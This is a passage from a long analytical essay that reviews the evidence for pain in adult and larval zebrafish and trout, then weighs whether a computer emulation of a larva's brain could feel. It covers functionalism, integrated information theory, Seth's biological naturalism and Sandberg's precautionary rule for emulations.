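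An independent laboratory could settle much of this by injecting trout with the original substances at the original strengths. Until one does, the case for unusual behaviour in injured trout depends heavily on a single research group, as Rose and colleagues rightly complain. They also quote a 2011 critique by Browman and Skiftesvik, who accuse researchers on aquatic animal welfare of ignoring negative results and forming hypotheses after seeing the data. That accusation concerns the literature as a whole and can't be used to determine which individual results are wrong.

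### Painkillers

If a painkiller makes an injured fish behave normally again, stress or clumsy handling is a less likely cause of its odd behaviour. Correia, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics*, ran one of the more careful tests of whether painkillers do this in adult zebrafish. The team included E. Don Stevens, who had failed to find the full effect in trout.

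The team first measured how often each fish flicked its tail. They then anaesthetized it and injected its lips with salt water (14 fish), 5 percent acetic acid (6 fish) or 10 percent acetic acid (8 fish). After half an hour of recovery, they recorded it for another 80 minutes. Both doses of acid reduced activity, and the stronger dose reduced it more. In further trials, fish that received morphine before the acid stayed more active than fish that received acid alone. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, cancelled most of this effect when given with the morphine. Morphine had no significant effect on fish that received no acid, so it was not simply making fish more active.

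Each fish received 5 microlitres of acid for every half gram of body weight, or 1 percent of its weight. For a 70-kilogram person, that would be about 0.7 litres of acid at twice the strength of vinegar. General illness might therefore explain some of the lost activity. The team also describes no group that received naloxone and acid without morphine, so naloxone itself could have slowed the fish. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if morphine reduces a harmful signal through the same type of receptor as in mammals.

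*Stress-Induced Antinociception in Fish Reversed by Naloxone* adds evidence that fish have such a system of their own.

After the team held fish still for five minutes, the fish reacted less to a harmful stimulus, and naloxone reversed this change. A brain that can reduce its response to injury has more than a fixed reflex. But this control would be useful even to an animal that felt nothing, because tending a wound while escaping could be fatal.

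Walters explains why painkillers are also weak evidence. Opioids work partly in the nerves and spinal cord, before the signal reaches the brain, so morphine may make a fish behave normally just by reducing nociception. People also call a drug a painkiller because human patients say it relieves their pain, and fish cannot report whether it relieves theirs.

Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003), in *Novel object test*, used morphine to study attention in trout. Trout normally fear unfamiliar objects and keep away from them. Trout injected with acid in the lips showed less fear, and morphine largely restored it. The team concluded that the injury had occupied the fish's attention. This finding is more interesting than a change in breathing because it shows nociception interfering with an unrelated response to danger. However, morphine also made both the acid-injected and the control fish approach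 the object sooner than fish without morphine did, which complicates the result somewhat.

### Choosing a painkiller and avoiding a shock

The experiment that people often find most persuasive has the weakest documentation. Sneddon reported that zebrafish given a noxious chemical spent more time in a chamber they normally disliked when its water contained lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The fish appear to give up a chamber they prefer in exchange for relief. This experiment is probably the main basis for the 2014 list's claims that fish take painkillers and accept a disadvantage to get them.

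When Walters examined those claims in 2018, the data were still unpublished. He suggested that the irritated fish might have moved around more and entered the chamber by accident, then failed to leave because the lidocaine had numbed their senses or weakened their muscles. In a standard test that avoids this problem, researchers would let an injured fish experience relief in one chamber, take the drug away, and see whether the fish went back. Walters knew of no published experiment of this kind in fish. Without one, the lidocaine result is weak evidence, though it is a reason to do the test.

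The evidence for avoidance is better. Walters cites a 2006 experiment by Dunlop, Millsopp and Laming in which goldfish and trout learned to avoid a place where they had received electric shocks. He adds that a shock may be aversive without exciting nociceptors, since it stimulates nerves and muscles directly. Fish can also learn to avoid harm after losing the forebrain, so such learning does not show that the forebrain was involved, let alone that the fish felt pain.

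Experiments that make fish trade off shocks against food or company would be more informative if they showed that fish decide flexibly in new situations. If a fish learned separately about a shock, a companion and a painkiller, then combined what it had learned sensibly the first time it met all three together, its behavior would be hard to explain with a fixed weighting. Mason and Lavery likewise consider some kinds of working memory and complex learning more promising than the usual tests.

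### The missing cortex

Rose and colleagues argue mainly from anatomy. In people, signals from an injury travel through the spinal cord and the lower parts of the brain to the cortex, and pain arises only if certain cortical regions process them in the right way. Patients who are awake during wrist surgery, with the nerves of the arm numbed, can watch the operation and feel nothing while the nociceptors in the hand fire intensely. A person with a severed spinal cord may pull back a leg from a stimulus they cannot feel. According to Rose and colleagues, the cortical regions that produce pain exist only in mammals. Key (2015) agrees with Rose that pain and emotion arose late in vertebrate evolution, along with the cortex.

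The lack of a cortex does not prove that fish feel nothing. The human evidence shows that a brain with a cortex needs it for pain, but it does not show that no other structure can produce pain. Birds also lack the layered neocortex of mammals, yet Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle count pain perception in birds as demonstrated. Anyone who claims that only a mammalian cortex can produce pain must reject that conclusion and deny pain to birds as well as fish.

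The argument about the rats depends on the same premise. Rose and colleagues say it is "widely assumed" that removing the cortex would make a rat unconscious, because human consciousness depends on the cortex. But Walters notes that scientists disagree about which parts of the brain produce pain. If the midbrain can support some basic feeling, the rats without forebrains might have felt the needle, and their behaviour would not show that injured animals can act this way without pain. The rats are still a good reason not to treat such behaviour as proof of pain, but they do not prove that it is unconscious.

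The case against fish pain is stronger if it doesn't assume that pain requires a cortex. Pain may instead require a type of circuit, such as one in which several layers of neurons compare signals and send the results back to the regions the signals came from. Fish would then not feel pain if no part of their brains had an equivalent circuit.

Work on the fish forebrain only partly answers this. The 2026 review *Fish welfare in a changing world* concludes that emotional states in fish involve structures homologous to the mammalian cortex, meaning that both descend from the same structure in a common ancestor. Homologous structures can have different functions, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. The review's conclusion therefore rules out the idea that fish have nothing corresponding to the cortex, but leaves open whether the corresponding structures do the same job.

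Evidence also suggests that injury signals reach the forebrain. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* describes recordings in which Dunlop and Laming prodded trout and goldfish with a pin and found responses in the spinal cord, the cerebellum, the optic tectum and the telencephalon, the forebrain division that includes the pallium. Nociception in fish therefore does not stop at the spinal cord. However, a soft brush produced similarly widespread responses, so forebrain activity is not in itself a sign of pain.

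Ohnesorge, Heinl and Lewejohann (2021), in *Current Methods to Investigate Nociception and Pain in Zebrafish*, suggest comparing the brain's response to a painful stimulus with its response to unpleasant but harmless ones, such as a tap on the dish or a chemical that signals danger. Activity that appeared only after injury would be a better candidate for a pain circuit. The wiring diagrams now under construction could show whether that circuit has the feedback that sceptics ask for. The two-way connections with the pallium in Harvard's conference poster are an early hint of such feedback, but nobody has shown what they do.

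For now, the lack of a cortex is not good evidence that fish feel no pain. Sceptics can still argue that fish lack the neural circuit that pain requires, but this argument is weaker. Nobody has established which circuit produces pain even in people, so nobody can show that fish lack it.

### Few C fibres

Rose and colleagues also point to differences in nerve fibres. In mammals, most nociceptors send their signals along C fibres, which are thin, conduct slowly and cause the excruciating pain of a burn or serious injury in people. Bony fish such as trout have few C fibres, and researchers have found none in the sharks and rays studied so far. Bony fish do have plenty of the faster A-delta fibres, which Rose and colleagues think serve as a quick alarm that makes the fish escape.

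The shortage of C fibres in fish is a good reason to doubt that fish pain, if it exists, is like human pain. It does not rule out every kind of pain, because A-delta fibres carry the sharp first pain that people feel when they step on a tack, before the slower ache. Key overstates the argument when he writes that bony fish "typically lack" the nociceptors that transmit pain, since Rose and colleagues say only that C fibres are rare.

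Some responses also last longer than a quick alarm would be expected to. Zebrafish that Correia and colleagues injected with acid were still less active 110 minutes later, when recording ended. Illness from the large dose might explain some of that inactivity, but morphine would then have relieved less of it.

### Normal behaviour after surgery

Fish often swim and feed normally soon after surgery, or after an angler has caught and released them. Rose and colleagues regard this as important evidence against pain in fish, because a mammal would probably rest and eat less. Walters calls the surgical observations anecdotal, and in 2018 he knew of no controlled studies of pain-like behaviour in fish after relatively severe injuries.

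Rose and colleagues weaken their case here by stressing that pain has little connection with visible behaviour. Soldiers and athletes sometimes report no pain from severe injuries, and male elephant seals and elk show little sign of their wounds while fighting. If an animal in pain can behave normally, a fish that feeds after surgery might be in pain. Feeding after surgery counts against severe and lasting pain that stops a fish from eating, but not against milder or shorter pain.

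Later experiments on zebrafish also show that smaller injuries change behaviour. The FELASA working group reviewed studies in which laboratories clipped part of the tail fin, a common way to get tissue for genetic tests. The clipped fish swam shorter distances, followed simpler paths and stayed nearer the bottom of the tank. Lidocaine in the water prevented these changes. Fish that were anaesthetised but not clipped swam much like clipped fish given a painkiller, so the anaesthetic did not cause the changes. More than one laboratory has found this, so the evidence is stronger than that from the trout experiments. It shows that signals from the wound alter the fish's behaviour for some time afterwards. But lidocaine works by blocking those signals, so these experiments cannot show whether the fish felt them.

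### Where expert bodies and recent reviews stand

The FELASA working group concluded that fish meet the criteria for pain "beyond a reasonable doubt" and recommended painkillers for many laboratory procedures. The 2014 article that introduced the criteria uses the same phrase. Lynne Sneddon is first author on that article, the working group's report and the 2003 trout studies, so the group's conclusion is not independent support for the criteria.

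The group also makes a weak argument that zebrafish must experience pain because they would otherwise be no use as a model for studying human pain. A company testing whether a drug blocks nociceptors needs only an animal with similar nociceptors. The group is more careful elsewhere, accepting that none of its indicators establishes pain by itself and that pain is hard to distinguish from stress. Given that uncertainty, its practical advice is easy to defend, because an unnecessary painkiller usually does less harm than untreated pain.

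Rocha, Félix and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics*, write that multiple studies confirm that fish can experience pain. Later they write that established indicators of pain in fish are lacking. These statements can't both be fully right, because studies need an established indicator to confirm pain. The review found 4,231 records on painkillers in zebrafish, but only six studies met its criteria, and all six used larvae.

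The signatories of the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) see strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but for fish they claim "at least a realistic possibility". They also think it irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animals. Animal Ethics, a campaign group, cites the declaration in its guide *Sentience in aquatic animals*, just after the less cautious claim that science has disproved the old belief that only humans can feel.

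The declaration's phrase "a realistic possibility" fits the evidence better than the language of reasonable doubt. The experiments are consistent with fish feeling pain but could also be explained without it, and the anatomical arguments against pain are not strong enough to rule it out. The declaration gives insects the same status, so it does not support a rule that restricts copies of fish brains but not of fly brains.

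## What larvae of five to seven days show

Most of the fish in the pain experiments were older than the larvae whose brains researchers have mapped. Those larvae had about one percent of an adult's neurons. An adult's ability to weigh hunger against electric shocks, for example, may depend on circuits that a larva has not yet grown and that an emulation of the larva would also lack. The case for or against suffering in such an emulation therefore depends mainly on what larvae can do.

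Researchers have tested nociception in larvae fairly often, partly because European rules on animal experiments do not protect five-day-old zebrafish, which makes them a convenient substitute for adults. They have done much less work on the harder question of whether a larva's response to harm is more than a reflex.

### Acid in the water

A five-day larva is too small to inject in the lip, so researchers usually add the irritant to the water. In *Reduction in activity by noxious chemical stimulation is ameliorated by immersion*, Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017) placed 25 larvae at a time in separate wells that shared the water of one tank. They let the fish settle for half an hour, filmed them for ten minutes, added acid through a hidden tube and filmed for another ten. Each treatment used 18 groups, or 450 larvae.

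| Added to the water | pH | Time larvae spent active |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or more tank water | 7.2 | No significant change |
| Acetic acid, 0.01% | 3.6 | Rose |
| Acetic acid, 0.1% | 3.3 | Fell |
| Acetic acid, 0.25% | 3.1 | Fell |
| Citric acid, 0.1% | 3.1 | Rose |
| Citric acid, 1% | 2.8 | Rose, but no more than in the controls |
| Citric acid, 5% | 2.6 | Rose |

The 0.1 percent solution is about as acidic as vinegar diluted fifty times. The team interprets the rise in activity as an attempt to escape, and the fall as the same response to real harm that adult fish show.

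In a second experiment, the team kept larvae in a painkiller solution for half an hour before adding 0.1 percent acetic acid. Aspirin at 2.5 milligrams per litre, lidocaine at 5 and morphine at 48 prevented the fall in activity. Lower doses of aspirin and lidocaine did not, and a low dose of morphine made the larvae more active than before. Flunixin, an anti-inflammatory drug, did not prevent the fall at either dose.

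Three different drugs worked, which is good evidence that the fall in activity depends on signals in the nerves. But no group received a painkiller followed by plain water, a control that Correia and colleagues included in their experiment on adults. Morphine can make fish more active, so it might have offset the effect of the acid without blocking any signal of harm. The analysis also treated every larva as independent, although 25 of them shared each dose of acid, so it probably overstates how certain the results are.

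### What the acid does to a larva

In the same year, 14 critics, including Diggles, Arlinghaus, James Rose and Brian Key, replied in *Responses of larval zebrafish to low pH immersion assay* that the team had assumed the acid excited nociceptors without demonstrating it. They pointed out that water below pH 4 damages the gills and upsets a fish's salt balance. They also asked why acetic and citric acid had opposite effects at the same pH of 3.1. They attributed the difference to the larvae tasting or smelling the chemicals, since the taste of citric acid stimulates zebrafish to feed. They added that an experiment is hard to trust if researchers count both more and less swimming as signs of nociception.

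The last objection is weaker than it looks. Steenbergen and Bardine found that larvae became more active in acetic acid of up to 0.025 percent. A later study, *Antinociceptive Analysis of Natural Monoterpenes Eugenol, Menthol, Carvacrol and Thymol*, found that they explored less at 0.05 percent. Together with the Liverpool results, these findings form a consistent pattern in which weak acid makes larvae swim more and stronger acid makes them swim less. The pattern could still be due to gill damage, which would also get worse as the dose increased.

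In a response printed with the letter, Sneddon and colleagues reasonably argue that painkillers would not repair a failing salt balance. Their argument about taste and smell, that no study shows these drugs interfering with a fish's sense of smell, is less convincing because lidocaine stops nerves from carrying signals by blocking their sodium channels, and nerves for taste and smell need such channels too.

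Their best answer is that heat has a similar effect without changing the water's chemistry. Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and Al-Nuaimy (2017), in *Impact of analgesic drugs on the behavioural responses of larval zebrafish*, exposed five-day larvae to 40 °C for one minute. The fish then swam more slowly and spent less time active, and lidocaine and morphine reduced the drop in activity. Sneddon and colleagues say the "same analgesic agents" worked against heat as against acid, but the study's abstract reports a benefit only from these two drugs, not from aspirin. Cold water at 7 or 10 °C also slowed the larvae. The team thinks this was partly stress or an anaesthetic effect of the cold, which seems sensible because morphine only partly restored activity at 10 °C.

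### Stress and the response to acid

Adult fish react less to an injury after a stressful event. In *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses*, Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017) tested whether larvae do the same. They exposed some five-day-old larvae to air for a minute by lowering the water, and kept others for ten minutes in caffeine or in alarm substance, which injured fish release from their skin. They then added 0.1 percent acetic acid. Each treatment used ten groups of 25 larvae.

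Air and alarm substance alone made the larvae slower and less active. Etomidate, which blocks the stress hormone cortisol, prevented the response to air, and the anti-anxiety drug diazepam prevented the response to alarm substance. When acid followed any of the three challenges, the larvae showed no significant change from their original behaviour. The team suggests that stress or fear switched on a mechanism that suppresses nociception.

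This interpretation has several problems. Air alone reduced activity and so did acid alone, but air followed by acid did not. If stress had simply suppressed the response to acid, the effect of the stress itself should have remained. Caffeine alone produced no measurable change, yet the response to acid also disappeared after it. The team also did not give any larvae etomidate, then air, then acid. If the response to acid had returned in those larvae, it would have been much better evidence that stress had suppressed it.

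The paper also reports inconsistent statistics for the fall in activity after acid alone. It gives Z = −1.48 and P = 0.0014, but that Z-score corresponds to a P-value of about 0.14, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The abstract says that acid slowed the larvae, while the results say that it made them faster. The larger experiment with 18 groups is better evidence that acid reduces activity, but the evidence that stress suppresses this response in larvae is weak.

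Lopez-Luna and colleagues do not claim to have shown pain. They say researchers still need to find out how the larval brain processes harmful events, whether such events change the fish's later motivation, and whether larvae can learn to avoid them. In *Fish sentience denial* (2018), Sneddon, Lopez-Luna and colleagues defend the larval experiments at length but also ask whether the response might be "only a reflex". They want further studies to test five-day larvae against all the criteria for animal pain.

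### Choosing between warm and cool water

Letting a larva choose where to swim shows more than only measuring how much it moves. Curtright, Rosser and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Nociception in Zebrafish*, put single five-day larvae in oval pools 20 mm long. One half of each pool was at 28.5 °C, the temperature at which the fish were raised, and the other half was warmer or cooler. Over four minutes, larvae avoided water at 31.5 °C or above, most strongly at 36.5 °C, and also avoided water at 24.5 °C or below.

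Mustard oil, which irritates nociceptors, changed these preferences. In a very weak solution, larvae avoided warm water more strongly. They also began to choose water at 22.5 to 26.5 °C over their usual 28.5 °C, as if the normal temperature had become uncomfortable. Larvae kept in mustard oil for ten minutes still had this reversed preference at least 15 minutes after rinsing. By 30 minutes they had no preference, and by an hour they behaved normally. Sunburnt human skin is similarly sensitive to warmth.

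Buprenorphine, an opioid painkiller, removed the avoidance of both warm and cool water without changing how fast larvae swam at 28.5 °C. It also reversed the effect of mustard oil, and naloxone blocked this reversal. The team also tested naloxone alone and found no effect, which makes the experiment better controlled than the morphine experiment on adult zebrafish. The work comes from a different laboratory than the acid studies. *Respiratory depression and analgesia by opioid drugs in freely behaving larval zebrafish* reports a similar result with fentanyl, whose painkilling effect in larvae disappeared when researchers blocked opioid receptors.

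A very simple rule could still explain why larvae avoid heat. Part of the avoidance may come from speed, because larvae swim faster in hot water. Suppose a larva swims at 2 mm a second in the normal half of the pool and 4 mm a second in the hot half. It takes 5 seconds to cross the normal half and 2.5 seconds to cross the hot half, so it spends only a third of its time in the heat without preferring either side. Larvae also avoided cool water, where their speed hardly changed, so they must also turn back or slow down selectively in some way. A rule that made them turn more often the further the water was from 28.5 °C would be enough, and a fish could follow it without feeling anything.

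### A drug that makes larvae seek heat

The same laboratory later used this test to search for new painkillers. In *A novel small molecule, AS1, reverses the negative hedonic valence*, Esancy, Conceicao and colleagues (2023) screened 3,752 compounds on larvae sensitized with mustard oil. Two compounds reduced the larvae's avoidance of heat. A third, which the team named AS1, made larvae choose the hot side.

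At low doses of AS1, larvae still avoided water at 37.5 °C, which is hot enough to kill them. At 1.25 micromolar they had no preference, and at 5 micromolar they strongly preferred the hot water. The attraction also grew with temperature, just as avoidance does in untreated fish. When the water on both sides was at a harmless temperature, AS1 did not make larvae prefer either one.

The simple rule about speed explains some of this. AS1 made larvae swim more slowly in the hot half and faster in the normal half, which would keep them in the heat longer. The rule explains another test less well. The team put mustard oil into the gel along one wall of a square pool. Untreated larvae swam away from that wall, while most treated larvae swam directly to it. AS1 also reversed the larvae's usual avoidance of darkness, so it does not act on nociception alone.

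Drugs that blocked D1 dopamine receptors stopped AS1 from working, and common painkillers did not reproduce its effect. Whole-brain images showed that heat combined with AS1 strongly activated clusters of dopamine neurons and parts of the forebrain that correspond to the mammalian basal ganglia, which are involved in choosing actions. A larva's brain therefore seems to mark a stimulus as something to approach or avoid in a separate step from detecting it.

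This is the most interesting evidence about valence (whether a stimulus counts as good or bad for the animal) in larvae. It rules out the simplest kind of reflex, a fixed connection from heat to escape, because such a reflex would have no positive or negative value to reverse. Esancy and colleagues call this valence "hedonic", a word that suggests pleasure and displeasure, but they measured it by where the fish swam. A robot could carry a variable with the same function, positive for approach and negative for avoidance, without enjoying or disliking anything, so the result doesn't establish that the larva feels the difference.

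### From nociceptors to the midbrain

Part of the pathway between the nociceptors and these choices is known. Zebrafish have several types of nociceptor within one to three days of fertilization. According to Ohnesorge and colleagues, stimuli that act on the receptor for mustard oil also activate neurons in the hypothalamus that make oxytocin, a hormone and signalling molecule. Activating these neurons alone makes the fish perform defensive movements. Wee and colleagues reported the larval experiments behind these findings in 2019. The experiments show that the hypothalamus, and not only the spinal cord, takes part in the response to harm. They cannot show whether a fish feels hurt when its oxytocin neurons are switched on artificially.

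Zebrafish larvae differ from adults in some respects. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, affects adults when injected into the lips but has no effect on larvae when added to the water, even at 300 micromolar. The zebrafish version of the capsaicin receptor probably lacks the site where capsaicin binds, and nobody knows why adults react to it.

Petkova and colleagues compared the cluster of neurons in Fish1 with the periaqueductal grey, and it may also be part of the threat system. Its cells are excitatory and lie in the tegmentum, the lower part of the midbrain. In mammals, the periaqueductal grey helps organize freezing and flight, and it sends signals towards the spinal cord that can suppress nociception. If the comparison holds, a seven-day larva may already have some of the circuitry for suppressing nociception, an effect that Lopez-Luna and colleagues looked for.

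The map cannot show whether these neurons respond to injury. The comparison also does little to settle the argument about feeling, because the rats without forebrains that sceptics regard as unconscious still had a periaqueductal grey. A larval version of the region matters much more to anyone who thinks the midbrain can produce feeling without the cortex.

### What larvae can learn

Lopez-Luna and colleagues listed learning to avoid harm as one of the missing criteria. Valente and colleagues (2012) trained zebrafish of different ages with visual cues and electric shocks, and found robust learning only from about the third week of life. Every fish in the current brain maps was much younger.

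In other experiments with simpler tasks, larvae learned much earlier. Aizenberg and Schuman (2011) repeatedly paired a light with a touch on the body, and larvae about a week old began to move their tails in response to the light. In 2020, Lin and colleagues warmed restrained larvae with a laser and switched it off when a larva turned its tail in a particular direction. Larvae in their first ten days learned to make that turn.

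These results are compatible if young larvae can learn to change one movement but are poor at remembering which part of a tank is dangerous. The training also differs in how often the fish receives the cue, how soon the harm follows and whether the fish can swim freely. So failure in one task is weak evidence that larvae can't learn at all, and larvae that succeed in another may still learn differently from adults.

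The heat experiment comes closest to meeting the usual criteria for pain, because the larva changes its behaviour to end something harmful. It doesn't quite meet the criterion that fish had failed in 2014, which was learning that a cue signals relief, because the larva learns an action instead. Such learning also doesn't require much of the brain, since fish without a forebrain can learn to avoid harm. A larva could strengthen whichever movement came just before the heat stopped without ever representing the heat as bad.

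Learning that lasted for days and affected several kinds of behaviour would be harder to explain this way. For instance, a larva that had learned to turn left to escape heat might also avoid the place where it was heated, and hunt less there. We would learn more about motivation from a single experiment that tested all of this than from another demonstration of a conditioned tail movement.

### When swimming achieves nothing

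Larvae also enter a state that lasts longer than a reflex, which researchers call futility-induced passivity. If the stripes in the virtual scene keep drifting whatever the fish does, as in ZAPBench's open-loop condition, a larva swims harder, then stops trying for a while, then tries again.

Mu and colleagues (2019) worked out much of the mechanism. Certain neurons release noradrenaline when swimming fails to move the scene as expected. In response, calcium rises in astroglia, a type of supporting cell, and builds up over repeated failures. Once the calcium is high enough, the astroglia activate neurons that inhibit swimming.

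Duque and colleagues (2025) found that larvae kept trying for longer after a brief exposure to ketamine, which doctors use as an anaesthetic and, at lower doses, against depression. Someone might therefore describe the passive larva as despairing and the treated one as more hopeful. Laboratories have long used a similar test on rodents, which stop struggling in a container of water they cannot escape. Antidepressants often make them struggle for longer.

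The other reading is that the larva is saving energy. A small fish that cannot make progress against a current gains nothing by exhausting itself, so stopping for a while before trying again is a good strategy. The effect of ketamine fits this reading just as well. If each failed swim added 1 to a tally and the fish stopped at 20, a drug that halved every addition would let it fail 40 times before stopping. Nobody thinks simZFish feels despair, though the counter that triggers its swimming is at least as complicated as this tally.

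Researchers could distinguish the two interpretations by testing whether the passivity affects other behavior. An animal in a low mood should also be less interested in prey, slower to respond to light or more cautious in a new place. An animal that is only saving energy should stop the useless swimming but otherwise behave normally. Without such a test, energy saving is the safer interpretation because it explains the same observations with fewer assumptions.

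The *Fish Fire&Wire* larva performed this task, so its wiring should eventually show which neurons connect the sense of failure to the decision to stop. The electron-microscope images also include the astroglia that tally the failures, but the recording misses their calcium signals because the calcium indicator was in the nuclei of neurons.

A minimal brain emulation doesn't have to include glia, so an emulation of this larva could lack the cells that make it give up. If giving up involves anything like distress, the model might not reproduce that either. Adding astroglia would make the model more faithful and would also restore the giving up, along with any distress it involves.

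### The pain criteria at this age

Larvae meet most of the criteria that a reflex could satisfy. Evidence is missing mainly on flexible decisions, and some of the tests that could supply it look practical. Larvae begin to hunt on day 5, so researchers could put prey in the hot half of a two-temperature pool and see whether hungry fish tolerate more heat than fed ones. They could also let larvae choose between plain water and water with a painkiller, and see whether the choice changes when both contain a mild irritant. The table applies shortened versions of the 2014 checklist's criteria to larvae about a week old or younger.

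| Criterion | Larvae | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Met | Several types within three days of fertilization |
| Processing of harmful signals in the brain | Partly met | Oxytocin neurons respond, but so far without a clear separation of injury from other unpleasant events |
| Changes in physiology and normal behaviour | Met | Altered activity and gene expression after heat or acid |
| Moving away from harm | Met | Avoidance of heat, cold and mustard oil |
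| Rubbing or guarding an injury | Untested | Acid and heat in the water reach the whole body |
| Responses that painkillers reduce | Met | Opioids reduce the avoidance of heat, and naloxone cancels this |
| Learning to avoid harm | Partly met | Simple conditioning in the first ten days, robust learning with shocks from the third week |
| Learning that a cue signals relief | Partly met | Larvae learn a movement that ends heat |
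| Choosing a painkiller, or paying a cost to get it | Untested | None |
| Trading harm off against food or other needs | Untested | None |

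## Whether a running copy could feel what the fish feels

A welfare case for limiting fish emulation needs two premises, that the larva may be sentient and that a copy of its brain in a computer may share any sentience the larva has. If someone puts the chance that larvae feel pain at 20 percent, and the chance that a copy would feel pain if larvae do at 50 percent, then the chance that the copy feels pain is 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5). Experiments on living larvae can change only the first of the two estimates.

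Whether a running copy could feel what the fish feels depends on what gives rise to experience. In a review of two recent books on animal and AI consciousness, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that we do not know which entities are conscious or how to test for consciousness. Functionalists, supporters of integrated information theory and defenders of a biological view would each give a different answer about a simulated fish.

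### The same organization in another material

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, opposes this view but explains it clearly in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). A system's functional organization includes its internal causes and effects as well as its inputs and outputs. On this account, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes an animal guard the wound, avoid the place where it was hurt and give up other things for relief.

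Functionalism takes a system's inner causes into account, whereas behaviourism considers only its inputs and outputs. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that behaviourists would therefore attribute minds to some possible systems that functionalists would not. An emulation comes close to meeting the functionalist condition by definition, because it reproduces the brain's internal causes. To attribute a mind to an emulation running on an ordinary computer, functionalists also have to assume that the right computation is enough. Seth calls this stronger claim computational functionalism.

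In the best-known argument that a running copy could feel what the fish feels, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts. Each part responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves and talks as before. If the experience faded, the person would still insist that colours looked as vivid as ever. *What Is a Mind?* treats this as absurd and concludes that a piece of brain contributes to experience only through its causal role. A replacement with the same role would therefore make the same contribution, and the same reasoning applies to each further piece until none of the original brain remains. The argument has less force if it starts with a fish, because a fish never describes its experience. A functionalist has to establish the conclusion for people first and then extend it to fish.

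Critics reply that no silicon part could do everything a neuron does. Seth gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of points. He also cites evidence that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which would make its signalling hard to separate from its metabolism. Block objects instead that the argument assumes its conclusion. If the material matters, experience would change during the replacement, and the person might not notice.

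A functionalist can answer the first criticism by adding detail to the emulation. An emulation does not have to fit inside a living brain, so it can calculate how nitric oxide spreads or how a neuron uses energy, wherever these affect what the brain does. But a minimal emulation of the larva leaves out most of that chemistry, so a functionalist could deny that the first emulation feels anything but accept that a more detailed one does.

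Seth also objects that a simulation usually lacks the powers of the thing it simulates, since "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer". A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Both examples are correct, so the disagreement is over whether feeling is more like rain or more like addition. Another commenter agrees about the calculator but says they have seen no compelling argument that consciousness works the same way.

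### Integrated information theory

Under integrated information theory, an experience is the way the parts of a physical system act on one another as a whole. According to Seth's summary, a network with the right physical loops has some consciousness, whatever its material, but a network in which signals travel only forwards has none.

Suppose two neurons in the larva excite each other, so that each physically changes the other. When an ordinary computer simulates them, two numbers in memory represent the neurons. The processor reads the first number, calculates a new value for the second and stores it, then uses the same circuits for the next pair. The numbers do not act on each other. The program contains a loop, but the hardware has no matching loop, and its physical layout is the same whether it is simulating a fish or running a spreadsheet.

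On this theory, whether a running copy feels anything depends more on the hardware than on the model. A neuromorphic chip can have a physical component for each neuron and direct connections between those components. Such a chip might feel something while running the virtual fish, whereas a laptop running the same model would feel nothing, even though the two fish could swim identically.

That consequence also leads to a serious objection. Engineers can remove the loops from a network by making a separate copy of its neurons for each time step. A looped network of 100 neurons that runs for 50 steps becomes a forward-only network of 5,000 that gives the same outputs. The theory implies that the first network may be conscious and that the second is not, yet no test of their behaviour could show the difference. Defenders answer that behaviour is only evidence of consciousness. They would test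 the theory on people, who can report their experience, and then apply it to machines. This is reasonable, but any verdict on a computer would then depend on a long extrapolation from human brains.

### Feeling as a property of living bodies

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from the idea that brains constantly predict their sensory signals and correct the predictions when they are wrong. On this view, an animal's perception is its brain's best guess about what causes those signals. Some predictions are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep it in working order. Seth links emotional experience, and the sense that things are going well or badly, to this regulation of the body.

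Seth then argues that the work of staying alive goes on inside every cell, including every neuron, as it keeps rebuilding its own parts and maintaining its boundary. A car factory does not make itself, and neither does a computer. He sees no clear division in living things between the material and what it does, so he doubts that anyone could copy what it does without copying the material.

On this view, an emulated larva has nothing at stake. If the virtual water reaches 40 °C, a number in memory changes and the computer keeps running as before. A simulated body would not change this, because it has no real condition to maintain. A physical robot would come somewhat closer, since it has to keep its battery charged and its parts intact, but it still would not rebuild itself. Seth allows that a machine might be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense, and he does not insist that it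 be carbon-based.

Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Robots can predict their sensory signals and keep their temperature steady. If those properties explain feeling, some machines could feel. Seth already gives a partial answer in his article, where he notes that machines do not regenerate their own material. But bacteria do, and few people think bacteria suffer. Self-production may be necessary for feeling, but Seth has to show why this property in particular matters. His argument relies on the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms resist disorder, and he describes the principle's larger claims as much debated. He also says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

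None of the three positions is secure enough to settle what an emulation would feel. Functionalism bears most directly on policy because it is the only one that implies software on an ordinary computer could suffer.

### Sandberg's principle

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 framework for emulation, proposed a rule for acting while this question is unanswered in his 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations*. BioEdge quotes his advice to "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and to treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a laboratory that would not be allowed to burn a live larva for a given purpose should not simulate the burn for that purpose either. In the earlier example, following the rule means treating the 50 percent as 100 percent, so the copy gets the same consideration as a fish with a 20 percent chance of feeling pain.

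The principle rests on the view that wrongly ignoring suffering is worse than taking unnecessary care, and doesn't imply that emulations are conscious. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Sandberg has also suggested reducing the risk of suffering by giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain.

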